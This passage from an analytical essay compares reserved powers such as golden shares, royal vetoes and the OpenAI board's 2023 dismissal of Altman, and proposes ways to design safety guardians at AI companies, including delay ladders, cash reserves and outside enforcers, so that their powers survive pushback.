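The trust's changing membership makes its future conduct harder to predict. Of the five original trustees, only Shah remains. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But his move showed that a trustee with no financial stake in Anthropic could soon become one of its executives, and a trustee who hopes to do the same has a reason to avoid conflict with the people who would hire them.

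## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anthropic's trust is the only power in the table that has not yet been tested. Of the other twelve, only the golden share in U.S. Steel and the Australian governor-general's power of dismissal clearly passed their tests.

| Power | Cooperation needed, or only withholding? | Legal footing | Who resisted, and their way out | Reasons given at once? | Outcome | Right, holders and belief afterwards |
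|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI board, 2023 | Cooperation from staff | Charity's own rules | Staff, managers and investors; jobs at Microsoft | Briefly, without details | Reversal in five days | Right kept, later reinforced; most directors left; little belief that the board can remove Altman |
| Ben & Jerry's board, 2021 | Withholding a licence | Merger agreement, hard to enforce | Unilever and the licensee; transfer of the Israeli business | Yes | Bypass after 11 months | Right on paper only; all independent directors gone; little belief |
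| Britoil share, 1987 | Cooperation from a new board | Company's articles | BP; none, but it kept buying | Little detail | Reversal after two months, for promises | Share redeemed in 1990; government stayed; bidders respected some other British shares |
| Portugal Telecom shares, 2010 | Withholding consent | Company's articles, contrary to EU law | Telefónica and most shareholders; an EU court | Briefly | Legal defeat; slightly better terms | Right abolished in 2011; little belief |
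| U.S. Steel share, 2025 | Withholding consent, though managers had to keep the plant open | Charter and security agreement | No open resistance; company needs tariffs and permits | Not in public | Held | Right and holders in place; belief probably stronger |
| Danish king, 1920 | Cooperation with a new government | Constitutional text, against convention | Majority parties and unions; a strike | Unclear | Reversal in a week | Text kept; king stayed; no belief that a monarch could do it again |
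| Canadian governor general, 1926 | Withholding an election | Constitutional text, against convention | Prime minister; the next election | Yes, to the prime minister | Prime minister won the election | Right kept; no federal refusal since, but a provincial success in 2017 |
| Australian governor-general, 1975 | Cooperation with a new prime minister | Clear text, disputed limits | Labor and its supporters; a strike that a union leader discouraged | Yes, but no warning | Held | Right kept; Kerr left early; a repeat would probably hold but looks unlikely |
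| Grand duke of Luxembourg, 2008 | Withholding a signature | Clear text, never used | Government and all parties; an amendment | Yes, to the government | Removal in about three months | Right gone; grand duke stayed; no belief |
| Dow Jones committee, 2008 | Withholding consent | Contract enforceable in court | News Corporation; the editor's resignation | Protest a week after the news | Bypass | Right widened; members stayed; owner follows the procedure |
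| Axon ethics board, 2022 | Cooperation from the company | None, advice only | Chief executive; announcing the plan anyway | Yes, within the company | Bypass, then a temporary pause | Board replaced; nine of twelve resigned; little belief |
| Meta's Oversight Board, 2023 | Cooperation from the company | Binding on posts, advisory on accounts | Meta; refusing the advice | Yes | Video removed, suspension refused | Board continues; strong belief on single posts, weak on powerful politicians |
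| Anthropic's trust | Cooperation to change directors; withholding for some risk reports | Charter and trust agreement | Nobody yet; founders and employees can apparently overrule it | Not applicable | Untested | Unknown |

### What goes with holding

Having a sound legal right to act did not protect most of these guardians. Portugal, whose veto a court found unlawful, was the only one to lose its power for that reason. OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and Luxembourg's constitution plainly let Henri refuse to sign.

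It is more surprising that withholding approval did no better than powers that need active cooperation. Six guardians only had to withhold something, and one of them prevailed. Another four needed people to work under a new leader or board, and one of those prevailed too. (Axon's and Meta's councils are harder to classify because they mostly gave advice.)

OpenAI's directors, Christian X and the British ministers needed other people's cooperation to use their powers, and they all backed down, the first two within about a week. But guardians who withheld approval mostly held out, so their opponents had to find another way to get what they wanted.

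Outcomes follow more closely from whether opponents had a way around the guardian's decision. U.S. Steel needed tariffs and permits, and Whitlam's party could not use its majority because Kerr had dissolved parliament. In most of the failures, opponents had an alternative that the guardian could not block, such as jobs at Microsoft or a constitutional amendment. Britoil is the main exception. BP had no way around the golden share but won because ministers did not want to run the company. Alternatives are also easier to recognise after somebody has used them. Microsoft had not yet offered anyone a job when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

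Giving reasons promptly was not enough to save a veto. On the day of Portugal's veto, the prime minister, José Sócrates, said the government was acting "in the national interest" (Hatton, 2010, *Portugal blocks Telefonica bid for Vivo*), but the European court wanted much more specific reasons.

Giving reasons probably matters more when a guardian depends on staff. Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) reports that the day after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote in an internal memo that it was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, safety or security practices. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said they would otherwise quit. The directors had not explained why the dismissal was necessary, so managers could only rule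 out possible reasons when they spoke to employees.

Anthropic's trust combines both kinds of power, and it is unclear who would make the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

### Three close pairs

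Portugal and the United States both used golden shares to veto a company's plan. A court ruled against Portugal's shares, while U.S. Steel obeyed the American veto. The shares' legal status is an obvious explanation for the different outcomes, but Telefónica also had far more at stake than U.S. Steel and might have fought a lawful veto too.

Belgium and Luxembourg are more closely matched. Both monarchs refused on grounds of conscience to sign a law, but only Luxembourg, where the constitution is easier to amend, abolished the power. Baudouin had also been more helpful to his ministers than Henri, which may have made reform seem less urgent in Belgium. Even so, the survival of a reserved power seems to depend heavily on how easily the side that won the dispute can change the rules.

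In Denmark and Australia, a head of state dismissed a government that had a majority in the lower house, and the unions were furious. Danish union leaders threatened a strike and the king gave in. Australia's union leader, Hawke, discouraged a strike, and Kerr's decision stood. Kerr had other advantages, above all a Senate majority that supported his new prime minister, but the comparison suggests that whether union leaders call for a strike can matter as much as how angry the unions are.

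### What remained after a failure

Nine of the twelve powers clearly failed. Five of those still exist, at least formally, while the two European golden shares, the grand duke's veto and Axon's old board no longer exist. In only three cases, all at companies, most of the people who held the power left. Christian and Henri kept their thrones, and no company could dismiss the British or Portuguese government.

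A right that survives may be worth little if the other side chooses who holds it. After the last independent directors left Ben & Jerry's, Magnum said it would appoint a chair who would select new ones (CFO Brew, 2026). *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (ConfectioneryNews, 2026) reports a further allegation that Magnum changed the bylaws so the board could meet with no independent directors present. If so, Magnum could control the board's decisions without abolishing any of its powers.

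Reserved powers sometimes kept more credibility than critics expected. When the government gave up its golden share in Britoil in 1990, the MP James Wallace said that many people would wonder "whether the golden share is worth anything at all" (Hansard). But bidders continued to respect the golden shares in the regional electricity companies.

None of the nine defeated guardians is known to have later won an open contest with the same opponent. The closest case to a recovery through a later success is Guichon's refusal of an election in British Columbia, but she held a different office from Byng and faced a different opponent.

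The Dow Jones committee recovered by a legal route, through a broader agreement, though it is not known to have used its veto since.

OpenAI has had both new legal backing and new guardians. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees, joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. That view gives managers good reason to think he would vote to halt a release.

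He is still only one member of the committee. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the restructuring, notes that all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee would therefore probably have to overrule a decision management had already made.

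### Why the failures are overrepresented

We can't conclude from nine failures in twelve cases that reserved powers usually fail, because these cases are well known only because somebody fought over them. A manager who quietly drops a plan leaves no record. According to Hansard, Lawson told the Commons in 1988 that the golden share had kept Britoil independent for over five years and prevented a foreign takeover. He may have been right, but there is no abandoned bid to prove it. The government also owned a large block of Britoil's ordinary shares until 1985, which would have put off buyers anyway.

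*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) argues that states decide whether to start a crisis partly by judging whether their opponent will resist. If resistance looks likely, only a strongly motivated challenger goes ahead, and such a challenger is hard to turn back. Threats made during a crisis therefore tend to fail in the cases where they are most credible.

The same thing could happen to two hypothetical company trustees, one firm and one weak. Each oversees managers who have 100 objectionable plans. Ninety are ordinary, and 10 are important enough to the managers that they would fight much harder for them. The firm trustee would stop 80 per cent of the ordinary plans and 30 per cent of the important ones, while the weak trustee would stop 40 per cent of the ordinary plans and 10 per cent of the important ones. The managers know these odds and go ahead with a plan if the chance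 of being stopped is below one half.

The firm trustee's managers drop all 90 ordinary plans. She contests the other 10 and wins three, a success rate of 30 per cent. The weak trustee's managers go ahead with everything, and she wins 37 of 100 contests. The weak trustee's visible record is better, although she has stopped 37 plans and the firm trustee has stopped 93.

Fearon points out that this problem can arise whenever people's choices both create a case and influence its outcome, as they do in every case in the table. BP and Telefónica knew about the golden shares before they bid, so they were probably among the buyers least likely to give up.

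Guardians also choose when to act, and may act only when they are already losing. *An Iberian falling out* reports that, within hours of Telefónica's last offer before the shareholders' vote, the Portuguese government asked a state-owned bank to vote its shares against the sale. The government used its golden share because it feared the bank's votes would not be enough. Similarly, OpenAI's directors acted after they had stopped trusting the information Altman gave them. When such a guardian has little influence after a defeat, some of that weakness was probably there beforehand.

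There are also too few cases to calculate meaningful rates. One of the six guardians who withheld approval succeeded (17 per cent), compared with one of the four who needed cooperation (25 per cent). Adding Guichon's success raises the first figure to two out of seven (29 per cent) and reverses the ranking.

A different definition of failure would also change the figures. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, a study of international threats between 1895 and 1985, treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. On that scale, Britoil and Portugal Telecom would probably count as compromises, leaving seven failures, because both governments gained something before they gave way.

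### Reputation or coordination?

The quick defeats at OpenAI and in Denmark seem to have had more to do with coordinated opposition than with the guardians' reputations. Neither OpenAI's directors nor Christian X had backed down from an earlier dismissal, so their opponents had no such record to learn from. The guardians lost when they came to believe that a large group would act together against them.

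Danish monarchs' long disuse of the power also fits the coordination explanation better. If politicians had concluded only that Christian was weak, a new monarch might have restored some belief in the power, but none of his three successors has.

Reputation is more useful for explaining why Unilever treated the Ben & Jerry's directors more harshly after the first lawsuit, though the cost of that fight was another reason. If a reputation can vary by issue, this explanation also fits Meta's different responses to rulings on posts and to advice about a powerful politician.

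Neither model explains Britoil very well, but Press's emphasis on interests fits it better. In Luxembourg and at Dow Jones, the other side had a procedure for getting around the guardian.

The two models lead to different predictions about OpenAI. If the board's 2023 defeat mainly showed that those particular directors were weak, replacing them with people like Christiano should restore much of the board's deterrent value. If employees mainly learned from it how quickly they could act together, new directors will make little difference until employees expect their colleagues to support a halt.

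## How to design a power that survives pushback

A founder who wants a reserved power to hold has to plan for the people who may resist it. Gadinis (2026) notes, in slides for a class on corporate law and AI, that charities, trusts and public benefit corporations give discretion to people committed to a mission but do not determine how they use it. What employees, investors and partners can do to these guardians depends more on pay, cash and contracts than on legal form.

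### Employees

Employees can judge a halt more easily if they already know what would justify one. The toy maker could announce that it will not sell any toy whose magnets come loose in more than one test in a thousand. If the trustee then blocked a toy, the designers could check the test results instead of guessing at her motives.

AI companies' promises are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's promise to pause development a score of 25 per cent. The review found the commitment clear but called for thresholds that would make the decision to pause unambiguous. The main objection to fixed thresholds is that they cover only dangers somebody foresaw, and managers can design a product to stay just below them. A guardian therefore also needs some freedom to respond to unforeseen dangers, perhaps by imposing a short delay.

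The person who holds the power should write down her reasons before she uses it. If the evidence is confidential, she can show it to a few engineers whom their colleagues trust and publish a summary. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record who supplied the evidence, who challenged a decision and who made it, before anyone acts on it. Only an outside supervisor would see the challengers' names, so junior employees could object safely. Showing the evidence to more people makes a leak more likely. A leak matters little if the decision is to delay a product, but it could ruin a plan to dismiss a chief executive.

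A dismissal also needs a successor who has agreed to serve and whom the staff would accept. OpenAI went through two interim chief executives in three days, and the first was trying to bring Altman back. Directors who review possible successors every year can get to know them without revealing any plan to dismiss the chief executive. A candidate may still back out if colleagues revolt, so the directors need a second choice.

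Money can make a revolt less attractive. In the earlier revolt model, an employee for whom joining costs $60,000 and success is worth $600,000 has a c of 0.1, so the guardian needs a strength of 0.9 to survive. Suppose the company promises a $100,000 bonus to everyone who stays for six months after a dispute, and guarantees that a planned share sale will go ahead whoever is chief executive. The guarantee cuts the employee's gain from a successful revolt to $200,000.

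| Protection | Cost of joining | Gain from success | Strength the guardian needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $600,000 | 0.90 |
| Bonus for staying | $160,000 | $600,000 | 0.73 |
| Guaranteed share sale | $60,000 | $200,000 | 0.70 |
| Both | $160,000 | $200,000 | 0.20 |

The two measures are far more effective together than separately, because the bonus is then large compared with what the employee could gain. But the table overstates their effect, because a returning chief executive could repay the lost bonuses, and the outside buyer of the shares might withdraw, leaving the company to pay for the shares itself. A bonus also doesn't persuade anyone that the guardian is right.

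Ordinary pay matters too. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, warns that employees whose pay depends on sales alone will not believe their leaders' talk of ethics. But safety is harder to reward than sales, because somebody has to measure it and some harms appear years after the bonus is paid.

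A staff vote, such as the one Anthropic allows on one board seat, makes it very easy to oppose a guardian. A secret ballot held two weeks after she publishes her reasons would at least give people time to read them, and nobody would have to vote in front of colleagues. Employees with valuable shares would still have a financial reason to vote against her. As a milder alternative, Strine suggests turning the board committee that sets pay into a workforce committee that also hears employees' concerns. Its advice would not bind a guardian, but it could warn her early that she had little support.

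### Investors

Investors who knew about a power when they bought shares have a weaker case for suing over it. Anthropic describes its trust on the first page of its prospectus. But investors can still attach conditions to new funding, as SoftBank did at OpenAI.

A guardian could have the right to reject any funding contract containing a condition that a safety delay would trigger. Some investors would then stay away, and others would pay less for their shares. With or without this right, cash already received is safer than a conditional promise. Zinner reports that Anthropic could once ask Google for another $20 billion, subject to conditions. Google's share purchase at the listing turned half of that into cash that Google can no longer withhold.

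Founders who want an override clause can set a high threshold, a waiting period or both. A high threshold protects the guardian in ordinary disputes, but also when she has made a serious mistake. With a waiting period, a two-thirds shareholder vote to remove her might take effect only after 60 days and a second vote. Her veto would stand in the meantime, and further tests might show who was right. This works well only if evidence arrives within 60 days and the company can survive that long.

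Shareholders could also have the right to replace a guardian without cancelling her latest veto. Her successor would then have to review it. Shareholders could still choose a successor who would lift the veto, but that person would have to give reasons and take responsibility for the result.

### Suppliers and partners

Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX's AI division, a direct competitor, under a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026), which researches companies for investors, estimates that moving to other suppliers in an emergency would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. If Anthropic's directors ordered a 90-day delay, SpaceX could give notice on the first day and withdraw the computers by the time the delay ended.

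A safer contract would have a notice period longer than any delay the guardian can order. It would also bar the supplier from leaving because of a safety decision or a change of chief executive. Suppliers will charge for such promises, often by insisting on minimum payments, and those payments make a delay more expensive.

Partners can also continue the forbidden work themselves, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023. A licence could exclude any model the guardian has halted and close copies of it. The partner would reasonably object that it might lose technology it had paid for, and would want a lower price.

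A promise not to hire the company's staff would go further, but it carries serious legal risks. American prosecutors can treat a simple agreement between employers not to hire each other's staff as a crime. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled a lawsuit over such promises for $415 million. California also refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. A temporary ban on recruiting whole teams might survive in court if it were part of a genuine joint project, but it would also take bargaining power away from employees who had done nothing wrong. Limits on the licence are safer because they leave people free to change jobs.

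### Closing off workarounds

The rule at Dow Jones covered the removal of an editor, and the owner got what it wanted through a resignation. At Ben & Jerry's, where the rule covered the grant of a licence, the owner used a transfer. A rule can instead forbid the result, whatever kind of decision leads to it. The toy maker's charter might say that nobody may sell a blocked design obtained from the company, under any brand. An AI company's rule could cover any outside use of a halted model, whether the company releases it, licenses it or sells the division that built it.

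Rules of this kind cover some harmless deals, and people will argue about what counts as a close copy. The rules can also become so vague that a court rejects them, as the European court did with Portugal's special shares. Clear examples help, and so does an arbitrator who must settle disputes within a few days while the product stays on hold.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of choices, including which tests to run and which incidents to call minor. A guardian who sees only the final report may have nothing left to object to.

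Managers also need a reason to follow the rule. Sharma argues that a company should name whoever overrides a pause and record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot wait until later to explain. The company should also decide in advance how to penalise an unauthorised release, for example by withholding a year's bonus. Otherwise a manager who expects the product to succeed may gamble that nobody will punish him.

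### An outside enforcer

A guardian needs secure legal funding and the right to sue, as the Ben & Jerry's case showed. Even then, she may lack the nerve to sue, or her opponents may have chosen her. Someone outside the company therefore needs the right to enforce the rules too.

Two state attorneys general have this role for OpenAI. A company that did not begin as a charity has to create the role by other means. Delaware lets the founders of a purpose trust name its enforcers, and Morley and colleagues chose Anthropic and its long-term shareholders as enforcers of Anthropic's trust. Other founders could probably add a university or a safety organisation, which would have less to gain from a profitable release.

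*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) concluded that no institution could compel a leading AI company to delay or withdraw a model, and that California's law SB 53 covered only reporting. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company first publish who can stop a release, which it can do alone. A contract with an outsider would follow, and then a law.

Strine puts more weight on law, comparing competing companies to footballers whose tackles get worse when the referee is poor. A law that binds every company also addresses the complaint that halting one just sends business to its rivals.

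Officials who enforce a safety power may be slow, short of staff or politically motivated. The American government used its share in U.S. Steel to protect jobs at one plant, and a future official might use a safety power just as freely. This danger is smaller if the enforcer can ask a court to uphold a guardian's decision but cannot issue vetoes of its own.

### A ladder of powers

OpenAI's directors went from privately doubting Altman to dismissing him, with no visible step in between. A ladder of powers lets a guardian try smaller measures first. The ladder below is a hypothetical example.

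| Step | How the guardian takes it | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | She asks, and managers have a week to answer | An answer, or a ruling that the material is confidential |
| Written challenge | She objects, and managers must reply before going ahead | A written reply |
| Delay of up to 15 days | She orders it with brief reasons | Nothing but her own decision |
| Delay of up to 90 days | She publishes full reasons and orders outside tests | An independent panel |
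| Block on a release | She sets the tests that the product must pass | Success in those tests, or an override after 60 days |
| Removal of a leader | Two-thirds of the board agree and have a successor ready | An override after 60 days |

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes something similar for a possible government project to build very capable AI. Any member of staff could start a halt, just as Toyota has long let any worker on its production line stop the whole factory by pulling a cord, without fear of punishment. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the project would have to make a case for safety before it resumed. Because people who want to continue may bias the risk estimate, a separate team would estimate the risk at each stage, and others would decide whether to accept that risk.

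Even the lowest step needs careful drafting. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's trustees can request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but that the company may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or when the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. A guardian could lose weeks arguing over such exceptions unless someone can quickly decide whether they apply.

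Regular use of the lower steps gives managers and staff a record by which to judge the guardian. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They think the most informative measure is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to use the power to stop. A guardian who has sent 40 questions and changed six launch plans has shown that managers listen to her, and she has learned how the company works. Engineers have also practised carrying out a delay, so a manager who refused the next one would break an established routine.

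Success on the lower steps may not predict success on more demanding ones, as Meta showed when it refused to suspend Hun Sen's accounts. The steps should therefore be close together, because a successful 15-day delay is much better evidence about a 90-day delay than a successful request for documents is.

A ladder of escalating steps also gives opponents time to prepare, as Grand Duke Henri's private warning did in Luxembourg, and some dangers are too urgent for it. The guardian should be able to skip steps if she explains in writing why a smaller one would fail. OpenAI's directors, for example, could have cited their distrust of Altman as their reason for skipping steps.

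### What a 90-day delay costs

Sharma recommends that a company's finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. For example, suppose a hypothetical AI company earns $1 billion a month from existing models, just enough to cover its costs. It expects a new model to bring in another $400 million a month and has reserved computing power for it at $250 million a month.

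The guardian then delays the model for 90 days. The company saves $150 million by using a fifth of the reserved computing for existing products. It owes customers $60 million for late delivery and pays 2,000 important employees $100,000 each to stay. With a 15-day delay, it would owe customers nothing and need no retention payments, but it would have no time to reuse the computing.

| $ million | 90 days | 15 days |
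|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue from the new model | 1,200 | 200 |
| Computing bills for the new model | 750 | 125 |
| Saving from reused computing | 150 | 0 |
| Retention payments | 200 | 0 |
| Payments for late delivery | 60 | 0 |
| **Cash needed** | **860** | **125** |
| **Loss compared with releasing on time** | **1,310** | **200** |

The company needs enough cash to cover the computing bills and other payments, minus the saving. The loss counts the missing revenue but not the computing bills, which the company would have paid anyway. This estimate of the loss may be too high, since some customers will buy later. But if customers worth 5 per cent of existing revenue left at the start of the delay, the company would need another $150 million in cash. A sensible reserve is therefore about $1 billion.

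Suppose the guardian starts with a 15-day delay, and tests clear the model in seven cases out of ten. In the other three, the delay runs to the full 90 days. The average loss is 0.7 × $200 million + 0.3 × $1,310 million, or $533 million. That is about 60 per cent less than if every delay lasted 90 days. In most cases the company also avoids the retention payments.

However, the reserve should stay at about $1 billion. The guardian cannot know beforehand which delays will be long, and managers who know the company can afford only a 15-day delay have little reason to fix anything. If the company could earn 10 percentage points more a year by investing the money in its business, the reserve costs it $100 million a year. Managers will be tempted to spend the reserve, so the guardian should have to approve any withdrawal.

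Testers may rush to finish if the first step is short. The delay should end early only if testers have completed their tests, and an unfinished test should count as a reason to extend it.

Other kinds of pause cost different amounts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes an option from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a company stops improving its best models and uses all its computing power to serve customers, which keeps revenue coming in. In a variant, the company uses the computing power freed by the pause for safety research, which earns nothing but might shorten the pause.

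Competition also limits how long a delay can last. The same paper cites an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On that basis, a regulator in the leading country could impose a delay of about a year before the rival caught up. A single company may have much less time, because its nearest competitor may be in the same country.

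### Repairing a power after it has failed

Before changing anything, the guardian's supporters need to know why she lost. If she misread the evidence, stronger legal rights would only help the next guardian repeat the mistake. If she was right but staff and partners refused to cooperate, new guardians with the same contracts and cash would probably lose too.

If the guardians must be replaced, the winning side should not choose their successors. An outside panel could draw up a list of candidates, or the departing guardians could choose from people employees respect. Keeping one former guardian preserves some knowledge of what went wrong, though managers may take this as a sign that nothing has changed.

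The next step is to fix the rule that failed. The Dow Jones committee did this well when it obtained the right to early notice of an editor's departure. A defeated guardian has little to bargain with, so she should ask for the change while her opponents are still embarrassed or want something from her, such as approval of a new appointment. She should also secure outside backing before the next contest. A regulator's promise to defend a future halt is more useful if managers know about it when they plan the release.

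She should then win something small before she attempts anything large. After the failed first use in the earlier example, the probability that challengers assigned to the guardian being firm fell to 0.27. Suppose a firm guardian gets her way in 95 per cent of short delays and a weak one in 80 per cent. Each success raises that probability only slightly, and she needs six in a row before challengers hold back from larger projects again. One defeat over a short delay would cut it from 0.27 to 0.09.

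She should therefore choose early tests where the evidence is strong and she has some support among the staff. But the tests cannot be so easy that a weak guardian would pass them just as often. A rehearsed halt under independent observation shows whether engineers can stop a release when she tells them to, which is a separate question.

### When the guardian is wrong

Every protection described so far also protects a guardian who has made a mistake. A cash reserve lets her keep a safe and useful product off the market for longer, and a high override threshold makes it harder to stop her. Founders may trust the first guardians, whom they usually know, but they will never meet most of the later ones. Fried and Reiter note that the first independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had served quietly on its old board, and that nobody imagined their successors would fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian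 conflict. Fried and Reiter expect the risk at OpenAI to grow over time for the same reason.

One answer is to protect short decisions more strongly than long ones, as the invented ladder does. A mistaken 15-day delay cost the AI company $200 million, so it may be reasonable to let nobody override a delay that short. A mistaken 90-day delay cost more than six times as much, and a permanent block could cost far more, so other people should be able to end delays or blocks like these. The weakness is that opponents of a sound veto know roughly how long they have to wait.

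Guardians can also be accountable without being easy to dismiss. A single fixed term removes the need to please whoever controls reappointment, and it limits how long a poor guardian can do damage. Strine wants directors to ask regularly whether they still understand the company's technology, and to leave if they do not. He also thinks American boards have valued independence too much and knowledge of the industry too little. Respectable directors at the energy company Enron apparently never learned that the company was relying on its own shares to protect it against a fall in their price. A guardian who cannot follow a technical explanation may wrongly block a model as easily as wrongly approve one.

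Finally, an outside panel could review each veto after a year. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge a decision by the evidence available at the time, not by how it turned out. Otherwise a guardian might behave like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. She could avoid blame for any disaster by blocking every doubtful model, and the panel could rarely prove that a blocked model was safe.
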